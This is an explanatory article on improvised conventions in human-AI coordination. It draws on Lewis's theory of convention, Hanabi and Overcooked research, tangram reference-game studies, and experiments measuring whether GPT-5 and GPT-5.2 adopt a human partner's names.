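# Should an AI partner adopt the conventions a human invents during a task?

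## What is an improvised convention, and what choice does it give an AI partner?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. They learn about their own cards from hints, each of which names a colour or a number and points out every card that matches. Suppose that partway through a two-player game, a woman starts hinting "blue" to mean "discard your oldest card", regardless of which of her partner's cards are blue. The rules give the hint no such meaning and the two players never agreed on it, so a newcomer would misread it. But if her partner works out what she means, the pair can use the signal for the rest of the game.

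A convention is one of several workable solutions to a recurring coordination problem, and it lasts because each partner expects the other to follow it. The blue hint is an improvised convention because one partner introduced it during the task, without prior agreement, and outsiders do not know it. An AI system playing as the woman's partner could adopt the signal, try to move her to a different one, or keep reading hints as most players do, and each choice is sometimes right.

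### Lewis's account of convention

The standard philosophical analysis of convention is David Lewis's, from *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as still arguably the received view. Lewis began with coordination problems, where people's interests mostly coincide, each person's best action depends on what the others do, and more than one combination of actions would work. For example, when a phone call is cut off, the two people can reconnect only if one calls back and the other waits, but it hardly matters who does which. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system for about a decade cut off every local call after three minutes, and residents settled on the rule that the original caller calls back. A rule that the person who received the call, or the older of the two, calls back would have worked almost as well.

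Expectation keeps such a rule going. The caller rings because she expects the other to wait, he waits because he expects her to ring, and every success gives both of them more reason to expect the same next time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) condenses the idea to "an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem". In Lewis's fuller definition, a regularity in how the members of a group behave in some recurring situation is a convention when the following hold, and when it is common knowledge in the group that they hold:

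1. every member acts on the regularity;
2. every member expects the rest to do so;
3. the members have roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
4. each member wants everyone to act on it, given that all the others, or all but one, already do;
5. there is a rival regularity, incompatible with this one, that each member would want everyone to act on under the same proviso.

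The fifth clause is where the arbitrariness comes in: things could have gone another way, and people would have been content with that too.

Lewis's definition doesn't require a large group or a long history. He counts Hume's example of two rowers who fall into a shared rhythm, even though their convention lasts a few minutes and they would find it hard to describe. A convention also doesn't have to be the best one available. Hunters who each catch rabbits alone, because each expects the others to do the same, have a convention on Lewis's view even if they would all eat better by hunting stag together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Seumas Miller thinks this case fails clause 4 of the definition, because a rabbit hunter has no preference about what the others hunt. That dispute doesn't affect the blue hint, since the woman cares a good deal about how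 her partner reads it.

The common-knowledge requirement has drawn more criticism. It requires that everyone know the facts, know that everyone else knows them, and so on. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* (Spike, Stadler and colleagues, 2016) reviews simulations in which populations of simple agents came to share a set of signals without any such knowledge. Agreement was more likely when each agent used only information from its own encounters. A signal between a human and an AI partner can keep working if each side acts on a correct expectation about the other, even though it is hard to establish whether a machine "knows that the human knows."

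Lewis also gave the simplest model of a signal. A signaller sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals, a hearer chooses between two responses, and both gain if the response fits the state. Two arrangements work perfectly: "blue" means discard and "red" means play, or the reverse. In other arrangements, which are stable but useless, the signaller sends the same signal whatever she sees, and the hearer ignores it. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that nobody in that position has a reason to start communicating, because the others will ignore her. An AI partner that never responds to invented signals keeps the pair in one of these useless arrangements.

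### Improvised and standard conventions

A standard convention is one that a wider community already shares, whether people teach it, write it down or simply expect it. The Stanford AI Lab contrasts cultural conventions, such as driving on the right in the United States, with personal ones, such as a handshake that two friends have made their own. Hanabi has both sorts. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) mentions that the community around one online platform publishes a whole system of conventions. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) gives two typical rules: hints should point to playable cards where possible, and players should discard unidentified cards from oldest to newest. Players who talk beforehand can agree on much less obvious rules. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) describes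 pairs who let an arbitrary colour stand for an arbitrary position in the hand. The woman with the blue hint is doing something similar without having talked to her partner first.

Her first blue hint is an offer, which becomes a convention if her partner responds as she hoped and they repeat it. Lewis explained this step by precedent. A solution that worked last time stands out from the alternatives, so people try it again. But a single precedent is ambiguous. If the card her partner discarded was both the oldest and the only one that no hint had touched, one success doesn't settle whether "blue" refers to the oldest card or the untouched one. Later rounds in which these are different cards can settle it.

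Conventions also differ in how arbitrary they are, which several philosophers, including Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor, now treat as a matter of degree. Hinting at a playable card is barely arbitrary. Bard and colleagues observe that beginners do it in their first game, because they can work out that a partner needs to know. Using blue to mean "discard" is almost entirely arbitrary. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) distinguish rule-dependent behaviour, which any pair would arrive at, from convention-dependent behaviour, which varies from pair to pair. An agent can learn rule-dependent behaviour once and use it with every partner, but it has to learn convention-dependent behaviour from the person it is working with.

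### To follow, to steer or to keep to the standard

A small game can model this choice precisely. In each round, a human and an AI agent choose separately, without talking, between the convention the human introduced and another one. Both receive the same payoff.

| | Agent uses the human's convention | Agent uses the other convention |
|---|---|---|
| **Human uses her own convention** | 6 | 0 |
| **Human uses the other convention** | 0 | 10 |

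Shih and colleagues use a game of the same form, in which two players each pull one of two arms and collect its prize only if they chose the same one. Both ways of matching qualify as conventions, because Lewis allowed one alternative to be better than another as long as each is worth following once the others follow it.

An agent follows when it acts on its partner's convention as it stands. It steers when it acts or speaks to get the partner to switch to a different convention. It keeps to a standard when it uses the wider community's convention, whatever this partner does. The convention worth 10 may be a standard one, in which case steering and keeping to the standard begin with the same move. If the human does not switch, an agent that was steering has failed and should reconsider, while an agent that keeps to the standard carries on.

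A best response is the policy that scores highest given what the partner does. If the human keeps using her own convention, the AI's best response is to follow it, which scores 6 instead of 0. Steering can score higher only if it changes her behaviour, because the 10 in the other corner of the table requires her to switch conventions.

If ten rounds remain and the human will never change, following earns 60 and the other two policies earn nothing. If she would switch after two failed rounds, steering earns nothing in those two rounds and 10 in each of the other eight, for a total of 80. With only two rounds left, steering her would earn 0 and following would earn 12. If the agent instead has a different partner every round, it has no time to learn a partner's convention or persuade her to change it, and using one person's private signal with the next earns 0. Its best option is a standard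 convention that most partners already know, even if a success with it earns only 4.

The agent also has to guess what the human will do. Lewis noted that a person should do her part of a coordinated solution only if she is confident enough that the others will do theirs, and that how much confidence is enough depends on the payoffs. In one of his examples, a successful match has a payoff of 3, a failed attempt has a payoff of −26, and the cautious alternative has a payoff of 0 or 1, so the attempt makes sense only above 90 per cent confidence. In the game here, an agent that assigns probability *p* to the human using her own convention expects 6*p* from following it and 10(1 − *p*) from the alternative. For a single round, it should follow when *p* exceeds 0.625.

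An AI that assumes its partner will pick the better option, without estimating what the partner will actually do, can get a bad result for both of them. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a small example. An AI player heads for a branch of the game that pays 8 if the human makes the best choice there. The human makes the other choice, and the team gets 1, the worst possible result. The AI loses along with the human because they share a payoff, whereas in a competitive game it would gain from the human's mistake.

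The choice depends on how valuable the human's convention is compared with the alternative, whether this partner can change soon enough to make up for the lost rounds, and who else must understand the convention. The last consideration is easy to miss in a two-player table, but in a three-player Hanabi game, a blue code that two players share can mislead the third.

### Three test games

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from three games. In a reference game, a director sees which of several items is the target and describes it, and a matcher must pick it out. They usually repeat this over many rounds with the same items, so a long description can shrink to a private name. Shih and colleagues remark that the task involves little difficulty beyond choosing among equally good options, which here are names. The game therefore isolates whether a partner adopts a convention, but it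 gives little evidence of whether the partner could do so while busy with something hard.

Hanabi uses a deck of 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, with three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5 in every colour. The team tries to build each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. With two or three players, each holds five cards. On a turn a player gives a hint, which uses one of eight shared tokens; discards a card, which recovers a token; or plays a card. If the card does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and under the published rules a team that loses all three scores zero. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players both the colour and the number of all the cards they need to play. Good teams therefore read more into a hint than it literally states, which does damage when a partner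 misreads an invented convention. An agent that takes hints to mark playable cards will respond to the woman's "blue" by playing a blue card, perhaps losing a life.

Overcooked puts two players in a small kitchen. In Carroll and colleagues' version, the players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, fetch a dish for the soup and serve it. Each delivery gives both players 20 points. The players can't send messages, and their conventions are divisions of labour and traffic rules, such as who fetches onions, who serves and which way to walk round the counter. In one example, the efficient plan is for the human to add an onion while the AI delivers a finished soup, but the human is clearly about to pick up a dish and deliver the soup herself. An AI that expects her to follow the efficient plan also goes for a dish, so both players try to do the same job.

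Later versions of the game add tomatoes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a human who cooks only with tomatoes and an agent that keeps adding onions to the pot, so the soup is worth nothing. The pair ends up in the 0 cell of the table whether one calls the human's use of tomatoes a preference or a convention.

### Training with copies, meeting strangers

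Developers often train or test agents for such games through self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself. Cross-play tests an agent with partners from separate training runs. Bard and colleagues trained a set of Hanabi agents independently and found that one used colour hints to mean that its partner could probably discard the fourth card, while another used the different colours to show which card to play. "Convention" here means a pattern in an agent's play, since these agents contain no explicit list of conventions. In the two-player game, the ten best agents of this type averaged 20 points or more with their own copies but did far worse with one another, with some scoring close to zero.

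Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with a new partner without agreeing beforehand on how to play. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) traces the usual definition to a 2010 call for an agent able to "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates". *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) applies the idea to language models that must work together through ordinary conversation, without shared training or an agreed protocol.

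Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents separately so that they cooperate well when they first meet. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a point only if they choose the same one. If the levers are identical, the strangers can do no better than chance, which earns them 0.1 points on average. If one lever pays 0.9 points instead, both should pull it, because it is the only one that stands out. An agent trained by self-play would never choose that lever, because it would have settled with its copies on one that pays the full point.

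Hu and colleagues explain that ad hoc teamwork usually lets an agent learn about its partner as they play, whereas pure zero-shot coordination allows no such learning and assumes that the partner has also prepared to play with a stranger. A human who invents a signal mid-game fits the ad hoc description better, because she hasn't prepared in this way and her partner has the rest of the game to learn what she means.

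## How do people create conventions with a partner?

Psychologists have studied how two people settle on private signals since the 1960s, mostly with reference games. These games usually involve odd shapes with no ordinary names, so each pair has to find its own. In one of the first studies, Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer (1964) found that long descriptions got shorter over repeated rounds. A shape first described as "the one that looks like an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" could end up being called "martini".

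### Names shorten within a pair and differ between pairs

Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) gave the game the form that later researchers copied. They used twelve tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric pieces. The director and the matcher had the same twelve figures in different orders, and the director described hers until the matcher had put his in the same order. Each pair did this six times. The study had only eight pairs, too few to learn much about how names vary between pairs.

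Hawkins, Frank and Goodman moved the task online and analysed 83 pairs in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019). The director typed messages about one target tangram at a time, the matcher clicked on a tangram, and both then saw whether the choice was right. Each tangram was the target once in each of six blocks, for 72 trials in all.

Directors used fewer words per tangram over the blocks. The share of matchers who sent at least one message fell from 75 per cent in the first block to 4 per cent in the last. About half of the matchers' messages contained a question mark ("is it standing?"), and others repeated the director's label or suggested a different one. Directors shortened a description after the matcher had chosen correctly and were more reluctant to do so after an error.

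As directors shortened their descriptions, they tended to drop whole clauses and modifiers together, leaving a noun or an adjective and a noun. They more often kept words that had set a shape apart from the start. If a director calls four shapes "a person" in the first round but only one of them "kneeling", then "kneeling" is more likely than "person" to become that shape's name.

As the game went on, each pair's descriptions of a shape became more consistent from round to round, while the names that different pairs used for it became less similar. Hawkins and colleagues measured this by turning each description into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers. We would expect both results from Lewis's account, since several names would work equally well and each pair has a reason to keep the one it has.

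In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) studied 151 pairs and found that partners became more accurate and used shorter descriptions mostly because they had talked about the same shape before, rather than because they got better at the game or tired of typing. Of the ten tangrams, five were the target in all five blocks and the other five were each the target only once, some early and some late. Accuracy rose and descriptions shortened far more for the repeated shapes. The partners also swapped roles after every block and their descriptions still converged, so each was taking up words the other had used.

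Before and after the game, each person also described twenty other tangrams, some of which resembled shapes from the game. The two partners' descriptions of these became more alike, although they had never discussed them, and the match was closer for tangrams that more closely resembled those in the game. The effect was small, with a coefficient of 0.03 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. Repeated naming may have spread to these tangrams more than a single mention did, but this is less certain because the interval around the difference included zero, although another statistical test supported a difference. Still, a partner who has learned that "the man" refers to one shape has some reason to try the name on a very similar one.

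People also form conventions without words. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, had 284 pairs steer avatars towards two targets, one worth 1 cent and the other worth 2 or 4. If both players went to the same target, neither earned anything. They could take turns at the better target, or each could keep to one end of the screen and let the random placement of the targets even out their earnings. Pairs who could change course during a round collected 84 per cent of the available money, compared with about 70 per cent for pairs who had to commit at the start.

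Pairs who could change course settled into a more stable pattern when the better target paid 4 cents than when it paid 2. With little at stake, they could coordinate afresh each time. Two cooks in Overcooked may likewise manage without a traffic rule until collisions start to reduce their deliveries.

### What happens when a partner breaks a pact

Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996) introduced the term "conceptual pact" for a temporary agreement between partners about how to think of an object, which is reflected in the name they use for it. In one experiment, the target was the only shoe among other objects, and people called it "the shoe". Brennan and Clark then surrounded it with other shoes, and speakers switched to something like "the pennyloafer". When the original objects came back, many speakers kept using this name, which had worked most recently, although "the shoe" would have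 been enough again.

Brennan and Clark found that speakers hedged more when naming things in the first rounds, with phrases such as "sort of", and less once a name was established.

Metzing and Brennan (2003) tested what happens when someone drops an established name. A listener followed a speaker's instructions to move objects until the two had settled on names for them. Then either the same speaker or a newcomer referred to one of the objects by its old name or a new one. Listeners were slower to find the object when the new name came from their old partner than when it came from the newcomer. There was no such difference when the speaker used the old name. This is probably because listeners expected their old partner to keep using the old name for the same object, so a new name suggested a different object.

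Listeners in that experiment were slower but still found the object. People also readily drop a name when both partners can see why it no longer works, as the speakers did when other shoes appeared. A change is harder for people when nothing explains it, as would happen if an AI partner switched from a person's term to its own for no visible reason.

### Carrying a convention to a new partner

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) let pairs play six rounds and then replaced the matcher with someone who didn't know the names the pair had been using. Directors went back to long descriptions and gradually shortened them again. Misunderstandings stayed rare, at about 2.3 per cent, so directors were judging well how much each partner needed to hear.

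Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, explain this with a model in which a person holds beliefs at two levels, about this partner and about the community. Write φₖ for the meanings that partner *k* attaches to words, and Θ for how meanings are distributed across the community. Dₖ is the record of exchanges with partner *k*: what the speaker meant, what she said and what the listener chose. After each exchange, the person revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

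P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

The last factor is what she already believes about the community. The middle factor is what that belief leads her to expect of a particular partner, and the first is how well a given set of meanings would explain that partner's behaviour so far. She averages over the possible values of Θ to get a belief about this partner, which she uses to choose her next message. She averages over the meanings that each partner she has met might be using to get a revised belief about the community, which she applies to the next stranger.

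The model also explains why names start long. A speaker weighs a message's chance of leading the listener to the right item against the effort it takes. Suppose there are two items and two words, and she thinks each word has a 55 per cent chance of meaning the target to her partner and a 45 per cent chance of meaning the other item. If she uses one word, she runs a 45 per cent risk of misleading him. If she uses both, he will be misled only if he misreads both, a chance of about 20 per cent. About half the time the two words will conflict for him, and he will ignore the message and guess, which leaves him no worse off than before. The longer message is therefore worth the effort at first. After he has chosen correctly several times, she is confident enough in one of the words to drop the other.

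Without feedback, she has no reason to become more confident. When Hupet and Chantraine (1992) asked people to describe the same items repeatedly for an imagined later reader, the descriptions did not get shorter, and some got longer.

The two-level model predicts that a director who has settled on the name "martini" with one partner will go back to a long description with the second, because one person's usage is weak evidence about everyone else's. If her partners keep accepting the name, her opening descriptions will get shorter. If people instead kept a single set of beliefs for everybody, she would use "martini" with the second partner right away. If they kept entirely separate beliefs for each partner, she would start from scratch every time, however many people had already accepted the name.

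Hawkins and colleagues tested this prediction with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played 16 trials with each of the other three members in turn, using the same four tangrams. Descriptions got shorter over the trials with each partner, got longer when a new partner arrived, and started out shorter with each successive partner. Names for the tangrams also converged between people who were not playing together at the time. Neither of the simpler models predicts all of these results.

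These groups were small and closed, and every new partner had been naming the same shapes with someone else in the group, so names could spread. Speakers changed in a similar way in an earlier version of the experiment, where each partner was new to the task. Fay and colleagues (2010) also saw gradual convergence in a drawing game, though with only four groups of eight people.

On this model, the woman with the blue hint would expect her current partner to remember what it means, but would not expect the next one to know. If several partners in a row adopted it, she would have reason to try it with a stranger.

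### Signals that work the first time

In reference games, partners develop a name over several rounds. Her first blue hint has no such history, so her partner has to understand it from the situation. In *Instantaneous Conventions*, Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016) studied whether people can do this in a wordless computer game.

The game has three boxes, each hiding either a banana, which both players want, or a scorpion, which both want to avoid. Only the sender can see inside. She can place white tokens on the boxes, and the receiver then puts axes on the boxes he wants to break open, one axe per box. Shadows on the ground show how many bananas and scorpions there are but not where they are. On some trials, a wall hides the shadows from the receiver. Each player knows what the other can see.

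When there was one banana and one token, senders put the token on the banana at least 95 per cent of the time. The revealing trials had two bananas and one scorpion. The table shows which boxes senders marked in the two experiments.

| Tokens | Axes | Can the receiver see the shadows? | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Both bananas: 98% | Both bananas: 100% |
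| 1 | 2 | Yes | Scorpion: 91% | Scorpion: 56%; one banana: 42% |
| 1 | 2 | No | Scorpion: 48%; one banana: 50% | Scorpion: 23%; one banana: 77% |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Scorpion: 32%; one banana: 68% | Scorpion: 38%; one banana: 63% |

With two tokens, the sender can mark both bananas, and a token means "open this". With only one token, marking a banana would get them only one banana. If she marks the scorpion instead, the same token on the same kind of box means "don't open this". If the receiver understands, he can open the other two boxes and they get both bananas.

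The wall makes that reversal risky. The receiver no longer knows whether there are two bananas or one, and if there is only one, the token probably marks it. The sender knows there are two, but she knows the receiver can't tell. Senders went back to marking a banana in about half of their moves in the first experiment and about three-quarters in the second.

With a single axe, the pair can win only one banana. Marking the scorpion would still work, since either of the other boxes would then be safe, but most senders went back to the simpler code of marking a banana. About a third did not, which is unsurprising because both codes win the same amount as long as the receiver reads the token correctly.

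In the first experiment, 22 students played 64 trials, each with a new, anonymous partner, and saw the results. Marking the scorpion was already the most common choice on the first trial that called for it, before players could have learned the reversed signal from experience. Receivers' choices showed a similar pattern. In the second experiment, 16 senders and 16 receivers took part on different days and never learned how their choices had turned out. Receivers opened both unmarked boxes on only 45 per cent of the trials that called for it, and on 33 per cent they treated the token as marking a banana. People can invent and understand a signal without having used it before, but they often fail without feedback.

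Misyak and colleagues call this process joint inference, in which both players work out which code makes the most sense given what they both know and what each can do. The wall trials are their main evidence that this differs from reasoning alone. A sender who relied on everything she knew would have marked the scorpion as often with the wall as without it. Many senders in the first experiment still marked it with the wall in place, so people set aside their private knowledge only some of the time.

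### Virtual bargaining and an objection to it

It is not obvious how two people could reach the same code by reasoning, because the sender's best move depends on how the receiver will read it, and his reading depends on what he thinks she would do. Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022) argue in *The Paradox of Social Interaction* that predicting a partner who is predicting you is circular. They think people avoid this circularity by asking what "we" should do.

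Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, propose that people can answer that question by each imagining what the two of them would agree on if they could talk it over. Each then does her part without any talk. Misyak and Chater outline a formal version that first keeps only the feasible agreements, in which neither player could gain at the other's expense by departing from the plan. It then ranks these by multiplying the two players' gains over what each would get without an agreement, a rule taken from the economist John Nash.

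Suppose each banana is worth one point to each player, and they score nothing without an agreement. With one token, two axes and visible shadows, multiplying the two players' points gives 2 × 2 = 4 for a plan to mark the scorpion and 1 × 1 = 1 for a plan to mark a banana. *How could we make a social robot?* (Chater, 2023) adds that simplicity helps players choose among codes with equal scores. The players could match the token's three positions to the scorpion's three positions in six ways, all of which would carry the same information. "Put it on the scorpion" is the easiest to state and remember, and it would work for any number of boxes.

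When partners share every payoff, neither can profit at the other's expense, so the best bargain is the plan that earns the most. In the earlier game, the human's convention paid 6 and the alternative paid 10, so two newcomers who knew both options would choose the alternative. An AI partner, however, arrives after the human has started using the convention. Chater allows for such history by comparing past agreements, which shape later ones, to precedents in case law. But he has no rule for how much a precedent should count against a better option, and he concedes that a general account of how people reach agreements may be as hard to find as one of human intelligence as a whole.

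Gold and Colman (2018) raise a more basic objection in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. Even if two people would have agreed on a plan, they did not actually agree, so it is unclear why either should expect the other to carry it out. They borrow the point from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

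Gold and Colman prefer team reasoning, in which each player asks what would be best for the pair and then does her part. If a player thinks of herself as part of a team and expects her partner to do the same, it is rational for her to choose the better option. But they doubt that rationality alone can require anyone to think that way, so their account also has to assume something about the partner.

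Chater and colleagues point out that people do treat unspoken agreements as binding. In a case they describe as real, one person tidied another's garden every week and received a bottle of wine each time. The gardener did not drink wine and the bottles piled up, but he felt obliged to carry on. Examples like this don't show that two strangers with no evidence about each other have a reason to expect compliance, so Gold and Colman's objection still holds for rational choice, but it matters less for predicting behaviour. If people usually do their part in plans they would have agreed to, then experience of other people is a good reason to expect the next person to do the same. That experience is of humans, though, so it is weak evidence of what a machine will do.

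### What a person expects after offering a signal

Chater describes two colleagues at a crowded conference. One has already registered. When she sees the other arrive, she waves, points to her name badge and gestures towards the registration desk. If the newcomer doesn't react, her colleague will assume that she missed the message and try again with bigger gestures. If the newcomer smiles but stays where she is, her colleague will think she misunderstood. Ignoring a signal she understood would seem rude, so if the newcomer has already registered, she can hold up her conference pack to show that she understood and why she isn't heading for the desk.

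A person who offers a new signal can reasonably expect her partner to act on it, ask about it or make clear why not. This argument comes from everyday experience, but it fits what matchers did in the tangram game. Early on they asked questions and confirmed names, and later they simply chose the right shape.

The rules of Hanabi don't allow players to ask questions or nod, so the woman has to judge from her partner's next move whether he understood her hint. If she hints "blue" and he discards his oldest card, she can tell that he understood. If he plays a blue card, she can see that he took the hint in the ordinary way. If he instead uses his turn to warn her about a valuable card she was about to throw away, she may realise that his discard had to wait.

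The timing of a counter-proposal also matters. In the first round of the tangram game, speakers were still hedging and matchers were still suggesting other names, so proposing an alternative was a normal part of settling on one. Once a label such as "blue" has worked several times, the human will expect it to keep its meaning, and a partner who suddenly treats it differently is likely to confuse her.

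## Do language models take up a human partner's terms?

Language models are fairly good at understanding names that a human partner coins, if they have enough of the conversation to learn from, but they are much less reliable at using those names themselves. In experiments with human partners, models up to GPT-5.2, from late 2025, mostly kept to their own long descriptions.

*Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024) was an early report of a gap between understanding and speaking. Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi tested five vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, in a six-round reference game. When the task was to pick out the picture a partner described, the best model did about as well as people, even as the descriptions got shorter. When the models gave the descriptions, they kept describing each picture in full. When told to be briefer, they wrote shorter messages but tended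 to pick different words each time, so no picture got a consistent name.

### Learning a pair's names from its history

Names that two people work out together can be obscure to anyone else. Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, tested whether models could learn such names by reading. They used transcripts of ten games in which people described the same twelve tangrams over six rounds. Four open-weight models, from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Kimi families, had to work out which tangram each message referred to.

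Without earlier trials to read, the models did only slightly better than chance, which was one in twelve. When they could read earlier trials from the same game, with the correct answers, their accuracy rose quickly to about 80 per cent. With trials from other groups' games, they reached only 30 to 50 per cent, so practice at the task doesn't explain the improvement. Accuracy was also low when Tan and colleagues removed the earlier trials about the tangram in question. The models needed to have seen a name in use, and could not infer it from the same group's names for other shapes.

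People who read the same transcripts did well from the first message, although they learned only whether each guess was right. An AI partner might therefore catch up after misreading a person's first few names, as long as it has a record of what each one meant. But the models in this test only read what people had written to each other, so nobody adapted to them and they never had to describe anything.

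### GPT-5 as a partner in the tangram game

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 alternate with its partner as director and matcher, swapping roles after each round. Each pair worked with ten tangrams for 50 rounds, divided into five blocks in which every tangram was the target once. The matcher could not ask questions, but both partners saw the target and the matcher's choice. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the human players, plus directions for formatting its replies, and ran at low reasoning effort.

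The researchers compared pairs of students, students paired with GPT-5, and GPT-5 paired with a copy of itself. They kept data from 109 students, who did not know whether their partner was human.

| | Two humans | Human and GPT-5 | Two copies of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first block | 81% | 54% | 56% |
| Accuracy in the last block | 93% | about 70% | 99%, reached by block 4 |
| Words per description, first block | 20 | between the other two | 58 |
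| Words per description, last block | 6 | about 30 | 56 |
| Lexical overlap, start to end | 0.23 to 0.43 | 0.23 to 0.30 | about twice the human pairs' by the end |

Mixed pairs improved a little on every measure but remained far behind the human pairs. The two copies of GPT-5 began almost as badly as the mixed pairs, at 56 per cent, and then overtook every other group, using long descriptions that hardly got shorter.

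Jones and colleagues calculated overlap by dividing the number of words that two descriptions share by the number of distinct words across the two. If a director shortens "leaping dancer, diamond head" to "leaping dancer", the score is only 0.5, even though every word in the shorter description comes from the longer one. The measure therefore makes human pairs look less consistent than they are. This penalty for shortening does not explain the mixed pairs' lower overlap, because their descriptions stayed much longer.

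In the transcripts of mixed pairs, the human often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt. Jones and colleagues give examples of this but do not count how often it happened. Their accuracy figures for mixed pairs also combine the rounds that the human directed with those that GPT-5 directed, so they do not show how many errors came from GPT-5 misreading a name the human proposed and how many came from the human misreading GPT-5's description.

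A second experiment tested whether the problem was only style. Jones and colleagues used a "humanlike" prompt to instruct GPT-5 to compare the figures to familiar things, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. With this prompt, GPT-5 might first describe a figure as "leaping dancer" and list its triangles, then later say only "leaping dancer". The experiment had 39 mixed pairs with the new prompt, 39 with the old one and 32 human pairs.

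With the new prompt, messages in the mixed pairs were as short as those in human pairs, and 59 per cent of the students took GPT-5 for a human, compared with 12 per cent under the old prompt. Accuracy improved somewhat, but both accuracy and lexical overlap remained well below the levels in human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 working together under the same prompt were brief, consistent and accurate, so GPT-5 could evidently produce short, stable names, although it could not reliably settle on them with a person.

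### Who directs makes a difference

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used pictures of baskets, which are harder than tangrams to compare to something familiar. The director described twelve baskets in order, and the matcher had to find them among eighteen. Each pair did this four times with the same baskets in a new order. Unlike in the tangram experiment, the partners could chat freely and each kept the same role throughout, so the results for human directors can be separated from those for model directors. The model was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off.

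| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy over the four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 32 | rose from 80% to over 90% |
| Human | GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of all in round 1, with no improvement |
| GPT-5.2 | Human | 17 | started at 85%, then fell by about 15 points a round |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | fell from 92% to 77% |

When a human directed and GPT-5.2 matched, the pair exchanged more words and turns than any other kind of pair, mostly because GPT-5.2 kept asking for confirmation, even about baskets that were impossible to confuse. Human matchers usually just typed "done" or "got it". The human directors' descriptions were only moderately longer for GPT-5.2 than for human matchers, and they got shorter over time.

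When GPT-5.2 directed, its exhaustive descriptions worked well in the first round. In later rounds it sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or described a different basket, and the human matcher could not tell. It also kept adding new words to descriptions that had already succeeded, so overlap with the previous round fell steeply. Some matchers asked questions at first and then appeared to give up. When asked afterwards whether the collaboration had improved over time, these matchers gave an average rating of 2.1 out of 5, compared with 4.9 from matchers with a human director.

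A person who wants to introduce her own names should therefore be better off directing, but establishing them may take a lot of effort. If the model directs, she can influence its wording only through questions and acknowledgements, and GPT-5.2 made poor use of both.

### Why the two studies disagree about AI pairs

In both studies, pairs of AI models given ordinary instructions kept their descriptions long. But accuracy rose to 99 per cent for the copies of GPT-5 and fell to 77 per cent for the copies of GPT-5.2.

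Members of both teams studied this together in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They ran 40 sessions of the basket game, now with five rounds, between copies of GPT-5.2 or copies of the newer GPT-5.5. In half of the sessions, they prompted the director to be "concise but informative". In the other half, they explicitly told it to use only one or two words in later rounds.

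The first prompt hardly shortened the exchanges. Pairs of GPT-5.2 averaged 1,251 words a round and pairs of GPT-5.5 averaged 710. The blunter prompt cut these averages by 63 and 76 per cent. With that prompt, GPT-5.5 used about five words per basket in the first round and fewer than three in the last, with labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye". By then it was repeating its earlier wording exactly, and accuracy was 97.5 per cent. GPT-5.2 also became brief, but its accuracy fell to 92.5 per cent in the last round. A stable label like "dark round basket" doesn't help much to identify a basket if several are dark and round.

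The joint study attributes the earlier disagreement to prompt style. This explanation is convincing for length, since Jones and colleagues' AI pairs became brief only when instructed to. It doesn't explain the disagreement over accuracy, because accuracy was high in the joint study under both prompts.

The information the models had about earlier rounds is a more likely explanation. In the original basket study, GPT-5.2 received the text of earlier rounds but not the pictures, so it had to work out what an old description referred to without the picture. The prompt also incorrectly stated that feedback from previous rounds showed different baskets, although the same twelve came back every time. In the joint study, the models received the earlier pictures and conversation, and the prompt correctly stated that the baskets were the same.

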